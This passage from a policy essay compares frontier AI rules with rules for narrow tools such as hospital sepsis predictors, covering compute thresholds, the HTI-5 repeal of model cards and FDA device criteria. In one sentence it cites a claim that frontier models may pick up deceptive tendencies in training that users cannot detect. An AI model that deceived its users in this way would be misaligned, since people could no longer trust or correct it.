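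The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In one experiment, those readers rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after statistical correction, and a larger follow-up did not reproduce it. The study provides little evidence about lawmakers, because reading five headlines is very different from managing a legislative calendar.

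In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found it largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They point out that the Biden administration's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risk. They also describe a case that runs against the crowding-out claim, in which concern about narrow models helped to stop a frontier rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California frontier bill, arguing in part that it overlooked smaller, specialized models.

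Of the 210 AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 42 states in 2025, about 11% dealt with high-risk AI or automated decisions and about 3% with frontier or foundation models, so frontier bills don't appear to have taken over the agenda. Even so, no state enacted a new standalone law on automated decisions. Virginia's governor vetoed one such bill, and Connecticut's senate cut another down to little more than transparency rules before it died. Neither state had a frontier law at the time. Gluck and colleagues link the resistance to industry and free-market groups, which warned that broad laws would stifle innovation.

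Colorado, which also had no frontier law, repealed its broad 2024 AI act in May 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the repeal as a likely response to federal pressure, including a December 2025 executive order that singled out Colorado's law. Another firm, Goodwin, attributes it to wider worries about overregulation in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Even the narrower replacement faces a legal challenge from the frontier developer xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

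Babwah Brennen (2026) notes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the federal government has opposed state frontier laws too. The frontier laws probably survived because they bind a few very large companies, while a broad law on automated decisions affects every employer, landlord and lender that uses a scoring tool. Babwah Brennen reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, but also at least six new state laws that restrict health insurers' use of AI.

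Some states have pursued both kinds of rule. California enacted SB 53 the same year its privacy agency was working on rules for automated decisions, and Illinois restricted AI in therapy a year before it passed its frontier act. The two kinds of rule mostly have different causes and opponents, and there is little evidence that one displaced the other.

The staffing version of the claim is more plausible. Hooker describes a severe shortage of government staff with AI expertise, and the growing number of models above the thresholds could make it worse. For now, though, the work mostly falls to different agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, while the FDA reviews medical devices. New York is a possible exception, because its Department of Financial Services will register frontier developers and also supervises the state's banks and insurers. If the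 department's AI specialists spend their time on frontier filings, they may have less for insurers' pricing models. Hiring records and examination counts before and after the law takes effect would show whether that happens. Comparing the progress of automated-decision bills in states that took up frontier bills and in similar states that did not would be a useful test for legislatures.

### Whether a consequence test covers too much

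Almost any office software contributes to some decision about a person, whether by totaling a loan applicant's income or sorting a clinic's waiting list. A law that covered all such software would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases.

Colorado's new statute defines automated decision-making technology broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, recommendations or other output that helps someone reach a decision about an individual. But its main duties apply only when the technology materially influences a consequential decision, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*. Data Privacy and Security Insider contrasts this with treating every business tool that involves AI as high-risk.

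Material influence is harder to determine than training compute, however. Cohere's paper acknowledges that regulators can verify compute from outside and that developers often know the figure early. Influence depends on how the buyer uses the model. One hospital may page a nurse whenever a sepsis score crosses a threshold, while another displays the score in a column that few people read. The vendor may not know how a hospital will use the score, and the hospital can change its practice later. A workable rule would probably have to rely on the use the vendor advertises and give the buyer its own duties if it uses the model differently.

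Regulators could also reserve the heavier duties for the models with the most at stake. A rough measure is:

expected harm = people scored × share whose treatment the model changes for the worse × severity of the result

A model's expected harm can be estimated from how many people it scores and how often it harms them, without reference to its training compute. A vendor whose model scores 1 million patients a year and worsens treatment for 1 in 10,000 of them would harm 100 patients a year. A smaller vendor whose model has the same error rate but scores 2,000 patients a year would harm one person every five years on average. Cohere suggests counting how many people a model affects, which would direct scrutiny to the larger vendor, even though each patient faces the same risk from either model. Regulating only models that affect some minimum number of people would exempt the smaller vendor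 because its total harm is low. That is close to the reasoning that critics reject when frontier laws count only mass casualties. Supporters of a consequence test have to decide whether they want to reduce total harm or protect each person equally.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with relative ones, so that auditors examine the 5 to 10% of models that score highest on an index of risk measures. She suggests that governments might rank general-purpose and specialized models separately, which could bring some hospital predictors under review. A percentile cutoff keeps the auditors' workload predictable, but it selects the same share of models whether all of them are safe or all of them are dangerous.

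Frazier and Reddie propose ratings like those on video games, based on a model's training data, the age of that data, the model's scores on bias tests and the uses it suits. A hospital could use a rating to avoid a predictor trained on outdated records. They would prefer industry to run the scheme without a statutory mandate, but a vendor with a weak model would then have little reason to take part.

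## The case for keeping frontier rules narrow

People who want frontier laws to leave small models alone think that medical regulators should deal with a bad sepsis predictor, and that frontier laws exist to catch a different danger early. They do not generally claim that small models are harmless. Training compute gives a rough warning of that different danger before a model is finished, but it does not show whether a sepsis alert works well. Much of the groundwork for this position comes from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research institute, and OpenAI employees co-wrote one of the main papers.

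### A danger to catch early

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using training compute to identify general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more. None of these links is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

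Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored near zero on a simple arithmetic test, and the ability emerged only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. If the jumps are real, a developer could build a dangerous model before anyone knew to test for the danger.

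Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments might want to act before a model is released. Policymakers often prefer to impose a fine or tax after harm occurs, except when the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for. In these cases, rules on how people use a finished model are not enough, because running a copy takes far less hardware than training, the weights can be stolen, and a pathogen designed with one copy can spread anywhere.

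A sepsis predictor does not fit this description. A thief would have little use for it, its errors harm patients one at a time, and a hospital can switch it off. A court can also order compensation for a patient's family. These are good reasons to treat narrow and frontier models differently, but suing is often difficult. A family can sue only if someone discovers that the model failed to flag the patient and that the failure affected the outcome, and many patients never learn that software scored them.

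### What a compute figure can tell a regulator

Counting operations is fairly simple. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 41,000 of these chips for 90 days to reach 10^26, so it would have to plan and budget for the run well in advance. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data.

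Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that developers must be able to tell whether a rule applies before they have to comply with it. Some duties, such as protecting weights from theft, apply during training, so a rule that covered only models with certain dangerous abilities would not meet this requirement. The developer might not discover those abilities until training had ended.

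Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine most of the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, putting extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler reject user numbers as a first filter for general-purpose models because nobody knows them before release. That objection is weaker for a hospital product already on sale, because the vendor knows how many hospitals have bought it.

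Compute does not work as a filter for narrow models either. Heim and Koessler say that a compute threshold for a specialized field makes sense only if compute predicts risk there and few enough developers would cross it. They are unsure that biological design tools meet either condition. Those tools depend much more on data quality than general-purpose models do, and they take about 100 times less compute to train.

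Compute thresholds suit sepsis predictors even less. By the rough estimates given earlier, fitting a logistic regression 100 times takes more computation than fitting one set of boosted trees, but that doesn't help a hospital decide which model will find more sepsis. A threshold of 10^13 operations would cover any calculation that takes a laptop about two minutes.

Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from rules on computing power. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A government can track those chips without monitoring most computers. Extending the rules to models as small as sepsis predictors would mean monitoring ordinary computers, which would greatly reduce privacy.

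Defining the frontier by capability instead of a fixed compute figure would still leave out narrow models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes this approach and describes the core of a frontier system as typically a foundation model with skills across a broad range of tasks.

These are strong arguments against lowering the thresholds. They do not count against a consequence test, which ignores compute altogether.

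### Sparing small developers

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold applies only to well-funded developers. A lower threshold would cover many more models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 above 10^23 operations, up from two in 2017. Even a fixed high threshold covers more models every year, and Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

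Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published a month after Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 frontier bill, argues that abandoning compute thresholds would be worse than keeping them. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Start-ups could not afford these tests, most of which would be a waste of time.

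Cost is a fair objection to testing every model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a sepsis predictor does not need those tests. Narrow tools would need different evidence, such as a report of a sepsis predictor's sensitivity and positive predictive value at several hospitals, which would probably cost much less to produce.

Training compute can also identify wealthy companies but not small ones. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations must have a lot of money, but one that uses 10^13 could be a start-up or Epic. Concern for small firms therefore supports exempting vendors below a revenue threshold, or giving lighter duties to those with few customers, in whatever law covers narrow tools, but it doesn't support exempting every vendor of those tools.

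### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree with the critics that training compute is a poor trigger, but want frontier rules to apply to companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

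Some of their objections to compute thresholds are technical. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned through problems before answering and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law has to specify whether that compute counts. If states decide this differently, a model could be covered in one state but not another. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the thresholds are "fine" for the temporary purpose of getting the largest developers to talk to the federal government, but not for anything more robust.

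Ball and Ramakrishnan's other reason is that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The two compare banks with drug companies. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped riskier. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank as a whole.

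A sepsis predictor is more like a drug. It has one purpose, and its safety has little to do with how well the vendor guards its secrets. Unlike a drug, it can get worse as a hospital's patients change, so approving it once may not be enough.

California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since its fuller duties depend on both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

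An entity-based law would not cover narrow vendors either. The sample wording counts only research meant to produce models that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a health-records company could spend $2 billion a year on software without falling under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not consider narrow machine-learning systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

They do criticize laws based on use, and their main example is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that did not pass. It would have required many companies to write impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance or health care. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

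Ball and Ramakrishnan make two further objections to use-based rules, and both are much weaker for narrow tools. One is that legislators cannot foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, but the use of a sepsis predictor is known from the start. The other is that users cannot detect deceptive tendencies that a frontier model picked up in training, but a hospital can at least compare a predictor's alerts with later diagnoses. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that impact assessments could be reasonable for insurers and banks that use AI to decide on coverage or loans.

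### Dividing the work

Heim and Koessler argue that some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, education or public services, come from the setting in which people use a model. They want rules on applications to address these harms, with the type of use determining which systems are covered. They write that most requirements in a full regulatory framework should not depend on training compute.

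There are practical reasons to have specialists oversee narrow models. A medical reviewer is well placed to weigh unnecessary antibiotics against missed infections. A lending regulator has to compare the cost of defaults with the cost of turning down people who would have repaid. Expertise in biological weapons is little help with either question.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that compute could still be useful to a specialist agency. The FDA might treat a large change in a device's training compute as one sign that an update needs a new review. But this would miss some important changes. A hospital that retrains version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on newer records may use about as much compute as last time, even if the results are quite different.

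The argument depends on sector agencies actually covering the narrow tools. An agency must have legal authority over a tool, use that authority, and conduct reviews that can detect a bad model. Heim and Koessler say only that other regulation "partially" addresses the risks of low-compute models.

Defenders of narrow frontier rules also cite the EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models in one chapter and high-risk uses in another. SB 53 has no chapter on high-risk uses, so in the United States regulation of those uses depends on other laws, many of them older than the software. Whether medical device law covers a given sepsis predictor is disputed.

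### If the agencies fall short

Supporters of narrow frontier rules say that gaps in sector law should be fixed in sector law. Sastry and colleagues write that low-compute models will need "other policy approaches", although their examples are dangerous specialized models, such as those trained on biological data. Transformer says much the same about racial bias. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that harmful uses of AI may require new laws. They also admit that they have no "very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier, but they are discussing a future in which models that can help with biological weapons become widespread, not claims software.

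On this view, a law is not flawed because it omits something it was never meant to govern. Fire codes, for example, don't address food poisoning, which restaurant inspections cover. A city without restaurant inspectors should hire some rather than add a chapter on refrigeration to its fire code.

Critics reply that a patient is just as exposed whether her hospital's predictive model escaped review because of a frontier law's definitions or a device law's exemption. They can also point out that nothing in SB 53's findings suggests the legislature checked whether another law covered narrow models.

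Both points can be true. The first is a good defense of how SB 53 was drafted, and it gives critics a reason to take their complaint to the FDA, Congress or a state insurance department. The second is about the law as a whole, so anyone who defends narrow frontier rules by citing sector regulators has to show that those regulators are checking the tools.

Fixing sector law can also take years, during which patients and applicants remain exposed. Supporters can take some encouragement from recent experience, since several states restricted health insurers' use of AI in 2026 while broad bills on algorithmic discrimination mostly failed. Legislatures seem more willing to act on one industry at a time, which leaves people unprotected in industries that lawmakers have not yet reached.

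## The case for fewer federal requirements on vendors

Supporters of a consequence test and defenders of narrow frontier rules mostly agree that someone in government should check a sepsis predictor, but they disagree about who. Others doubt that new federal duties on vendors would help. They think the burdens of such duties outweigh the benefits, and that hospitals can judge tools better than regulators can. This view prevailed in October 2026, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) repealed rules that made vendors explain the predictive models inside hospital record systems.

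### Why buyers might judge better than regulators

A hospital is much better equipped to judge a model it buys than a patient is to judge a medicine. It employs clinicians and analysts, holds the records that show which patients developed sepsis, and can run a model silently for a month before any nurse sees an alert. A bad choice also hurts the hospital, because false alarms waste staff time. A regulator has to write one rule for a 900-bed teaching hospital and a 20-bed rural one, and may take years to correct a mistake.

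Federal duties also tend to cost a small vendor as much as a large one. The safety-enhanced design requirement, for example, makes vendors of certified record software recruit at least ten people to test certain functions. The agency in charge, ASTP/ONC, proposed dropping the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) and estimated its cost at $8,000 to $12,000 a year for each function that needs testing. Testing a product with nine of these functions would cost $72,000 to $108,000 a year, which is trivial for Epic but 7 to 11% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $1 million.

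Vendors that avoid the duties can gain an advantage over those that must comply. When a specific duty is removed, contract law, malpractice suits against hospitals and, for some tools, FDA review remain.

This argument is weakest where the hospital's interests differ from the patient's. Hospitals deal with false alarms every day, but when a model misses a case of sepsis, the patient bears most of the harm, and the hospital may never connect a resulting death to the software. Hospitals could therefore be good at rejecting models that raise too many false alarms and much worse at noticing models that miss cases. It is also unclear whether hospitals have the staff to check the models.

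### What HTI-1 required

The federal certification program for electronic health records is the best recent test of the argument. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, sets the certification criteria for the software. The program is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. According to National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

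ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule on January 9, 2024, replacing an older criterion on clinical decision support with a new one on "decision support interventions", which covered predictive models. The definition included any technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis that supports a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition did not depend on a tool's risk level or intended use, so it could apply to minor scheduling aids as well as sepsis alerts.

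From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes" covering the tool's origin, purpose, training data, testing and performance. ONC and others call this kind of structured disclosure a model card. The examples below come from the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) by HIMSS, a health-technology association, and *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's essay on the repeal. The right-hand column applies them to a sepsis predictor.

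| Kind of attribute | Examples | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Developer, funding source, release and revision dates | Whether the version on sale is the one in a published study |
| Purpose | Output, intended use, out-of-scope use | Whether the developer meant it for emergency departments or only for wards |
| Inputs | Use of demographic data, social circumstances and health status | Whether race or housing affects the score |
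| Development | Descriptions of training and test data | Whether the training patients resemble its own |
| Quality | Validation, performance, known risks and limits | What sensitivity the vendor found, and where |
| Upkeep | Plans for maintenance and monitoring | Who will notice if accuracy falls |

The software had to present the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. According to Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023), vendors also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied and, from January 1, 2025, review and update both the attributes and their risk practices as necessary.

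HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply by disclosing that its model performed badly. It also did not require vendors to offer predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the idea behind the rule, which was that users with enough technical information could decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. HTI-1 therefore already left the judgment to buyers, and the argument since then has been about whether vendors must give buyers the information they would need to make it.

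The rule also had a gap where a hospital ran another company's model inside its record system. ONC had proposed requiring the software to tell users clearly when another party's attributes were unavailable, but dropped the requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

### What HTI-5 removes, and when

ONC proposed the repeal on December 29, 2025, as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. The final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. It takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three amending instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress on major rules, gives the main effective date as December 28, 2026 in *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors must meet the source attribute and risk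 management requirements until that date.

The final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the decision support criterion no longer requires vendors to build or maintain screens that show the attributes, or to keep the attributes up to date. Vendors also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practices change.

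### The agency's reasons

ONC's main reason was that nobody seemed to be using the cards. Vendors had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes while treating patients. In its proposal, ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own data. ONC concluded that its assumption in HTI-1, that hospitals and clinicians would value this information when choosing tools, "was incorrect".

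The proposal also revisited HTI-1's forecast of benefits, which used sepsis as one of two worked examples. ONC had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. By the end of 2025, ONC had found no published research showing that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

A second complaint was that the rule treated companies unequally. HTI-1 required developers of certified record systems to provide model cards, while other technology firms could sell similar tools without them. The record vendors' trade association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC lacked the legal authority to extend the requirement to everyone, and chose to remove it instead.

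Vendors also objected that HTI-1 was too broad. It required their software to support predictive tools that used any item on a national list of standard health data, including telephone numbers, which hardly any clinical model would need. That is a good reason to shorten the list, as ONC proposed, but a much weaker reason to drop the requirement that vendors describe their training data.

Politics also played a part. President Trump had revoked the Biden executive orders that ONC cited when it adopted the criterion, and had ordered agencies to rescind actions that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The agency acknowledged, however, that it had proposed the cards more than six months before the most relevant of the revoked orders was issued.

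According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons in the final rule. It said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The third reason depends partly on whether the FDA treats a given tool as a medical device. Nonalgorithmic argues that many tools inside the record fall outside device review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum standard for them. That rule is aimed at unequal treatment, and a model that missed half of all sepsis cases in every group of patients would not be discriminatory.

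### What the $1.55 billion covers

HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, discounted at 7% a year, so that a dollar saved next year counts for about 93 cents today. The present value of a constant yearly saving that never ends is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, which here gives about $1.54 billion and matches HHS's total apart from rounding.

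The figure covers the whole rule, so the model cards account for only part of it. The proposal's figures imply a rough upper limit on their share. Its total of $1.53 billion is about $107 million a year, of which $60 million to $97 million came from removing the criteria that ONC then wanted to abolish, including safety-enhanced design. That left $10 million to $47 million a year for all the revised criteria and lighter reporting duties, including the cards.

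The final total barely changed, even though ONC removed 14 criteria instead of 34. This is partly because some of the criteria it kept had been cheap to meet. The 13 on privacy and security, for example, accounted for only $4 million to $8 million a year. ONC also kept safety-enhanced design, but vendors can now attest that they meet it instead of running laboratory tests, which probably preserves much of that saving.

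The estimates are uncertain. ONC knew of no published evidence on what it costs to maintain certification, so it devised its own method for the criteria it proposed to remove. It multiplied the original development cost of each criterion by a fraction based partly on what vendors had told it. It then priced each hour at $139, double the average wage of a software developer, to allow for benefits and overheads.

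The estimated total excludes hospitals' costs, such as the staff time needed if 95 health systems each have to ask Epic for information that one card used to supply. ONC also does not expect hospitals to receive the savings directly. It assumes that vendors will spend the money on innovation instead of cutting prices.

If the cards cost vendors the full $47 million a year, or $470 million over ten years, they would have paid for themselves by delivering about a sixth of the $3 billion in benefits that ONC once predicted from sepsis alone. The deregulatory case therefore rests much more on the claim that the cards did almost no good than on the claim that they were expensive. Vendors had also paid to build the first set of screens by the end of 2024, and repeal cannot recover that money.

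### Whether anyone used the cards

Neither side has much evidence. ONC is right that defenders of a rule should be able to point to some benefit, especially when billions were promised. But ONC began looking early, since hospitals first received the cards at the start of 2025 and the proposal came out before the year ended. A hospital that read a card in March, tested the model over the summer and rejected it in the autumn would have had little time to publish anything. The vendors' letter that ONC cited as evidence of clinicians' lack of interest is dated April 16, 2025, less than four months after the duty began.

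The vendors also had a stake in the outcome. Software can record who opens a screen, so they could probably have settled part of the question, but the proposal cites no such records.

Even perfect logs of bedside use would have missed many of the ways a model card can be useful. A nurse who has just received a sepsis alert needs to look at the patient, and a description of the training data won't help her do that. The committee that chose the model six months earlier could have used that description, and so could an analyst trying to find out why alerts had doubled. A single reading of the card before a purchase might affect thousands of patients. ONC's search did include administrators, but a lack of public evidence is weak evidence of what happens in a committee that publishes no minutes.

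Research on the cards would need to track what hospitals buy. It could compare the models they chose before and after January 2025, or ask a sample of committees which documents they had relied on. The repeal also offers a test of whether hospitals value the attributes, since those that do should start to demand them in contracts once the federal duty ends.

### What the commenters said

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some said the cards' real users were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, who could ask for a card as evidence before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. ONC accepted that transparency had value but removed the requirement.

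The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health record systems, was "pleased" that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its statement does not mention the cards.

ONC did drop another proposal, to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, after most commenters objected. Health care providers feared that vendors would drop the protections to save money, leaving each hospital to check for them itself. Small and rural providers worried most, because they had the least power to get such terms into a contract. This account comes from Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that supports the final rule and recommends shares in Oracle, a large record vendor.

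Gayed defends treating the two sets of requirements differently. Security should stay a federal matter because buyers have difficulty verifying it, while the market can settle how vendors explain their AI because that is a design choice. This argument holds for the layout of a screen but is weaker for its contents. A hospital can, at least in principle, measure a sepsis model's sensitivity on its own patients, but local testing cannot reveal which hospitals supplied the training data or who paid for the work. Those facts are as hard to verify from outside as encryption is, and a rural hospital has no more bargaining power when it asks for them than when it asks for better security.

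ONC also argued that vendors would keep most functions without a mandate because customers already depended on them. For the function that merges outside records into a patient's chart, ONC could show that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications in a year. It had no similar evidence for the cards. If ONC is right that nobody reads them, vendors have little reason to keep them. If the commenters are right, enough hospitals may ask for the cards that vendors keep producing them. Hospitals would then lose less from the change, and vendors would save less than ONC expects.

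For now, the buyer has to do this work. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. It also advises them to do their own monitoring and record which alerts staff override. Large health systems can probably get such contract terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

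## When a prediction tool counts as a medical device

ONC repealed the model card requirement partly because it considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA. For sepsis predictors, this makes sense only if the software counts as a medical device, because the FDA cannot review software that doesn't. Congress defined which software counts in 2016, and the FDA explained its interpretation in 2022 and 2026, treating sepsis alerts as devices both times. Even so, the most widely used sepsis predictor in American hospitals has apparently never gone through FDA review.

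### The four criteria, applied to a sepsis predictor

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device broadly enough to include software for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E), which takes some clinical decision support out of that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the four criteria that exempt software must meet. In plainer words:

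1. Input signals: the software is not meant to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient or about medicine in general.
3. Recommendations: it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
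4. Independent review: it lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any one of these criteria is a medical device. The vendor makes the initial judgment and does not have to tell the FDA that it considers a product exempt.

A sepsis predictor probably meets the input-signal criterion for non-device software if it uses ordinary entries in the patient's record. The FDA treats a single lab result or a routine blood pressure reading as medical information, but closely repeated measurements as a pattern. Its examples of devices include software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous samples and gives no cutoff. A predictor might therefore meet the criterion on a ward where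 nurses check vital signs a few times a day, but not in an intensive care unit, where readings arrive constantly.

The medical information criterion is also fairly easy to meet. Epic's model uses the kind of information that clinicians routinely discuss. An unusual input could still fail it, because the FDA wants "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, to support the input's relevance. A vendor that searches hundreds of candidate variables, as Epic did, may find one that predicts sepsis for no known medical reason.

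The recommendation criterion is harder. The FDA accepts software that gives a clinician options, such as a ranked list of treatments, but not software that provides "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A sepsis alert names one disease in one patient. Vendors could reply that the software only predicts and the clinician still decides. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher at Duke University, told MedTech Dive in 2022 that people had distinguished predicting sepsis from diagnosing it, and that the FDA had now decided a predictive score was a device too. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, objected in the same article that the agency must have a low opinion of doctors if it thinks software can "direct" them.

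For the independent-review criterion, the FDA considers both the time and the information available to the user. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), and the agency argues that urgency makes this worse by leaving them less time to consider anything else. It therefore concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion. Sepsis treatment involves such decisions, since an hour's delay raises the risk of death.

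Even if the decision were not urgent, the vendor would still have to explain the tool. The FDA expects a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, even for proprietary software. In one of its examples, a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the model is still a device because the vendor does not adequately disclose the model's inputs, describe how the cases were distributed across sites or show which variables drove a recommendation.

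The weak point in the FDA's position is that the statute does not mention time. A vendor could argue that the law's requirement for independent review is met if a physician can check the patient's pulse, lactate and white-cell count in the chart in two minutes. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) describes criticism that the FDA's reading was narrower than Congress intended. The agency's guidance is not binding, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FDA's reading seems reasonable for an alert that interrupts a busy nurse, but a court could disagree.

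### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Outside commentators disagree about how much the revision loosened the rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Medmarc, which insures device companies, says in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* that the rewrite "significantly relaxes" the rules. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say the agency now reads the exemption more broadly and ask whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

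The differences between the new text and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explain much of the disagreement. The revision changed little for urgent alerts but a good deal for slower predictions.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
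| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and does not intend to enforce the rules for some longer-term scores |
| Time-critical decision | Fails both the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Fails the independent-review criterion |
| Alert for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |

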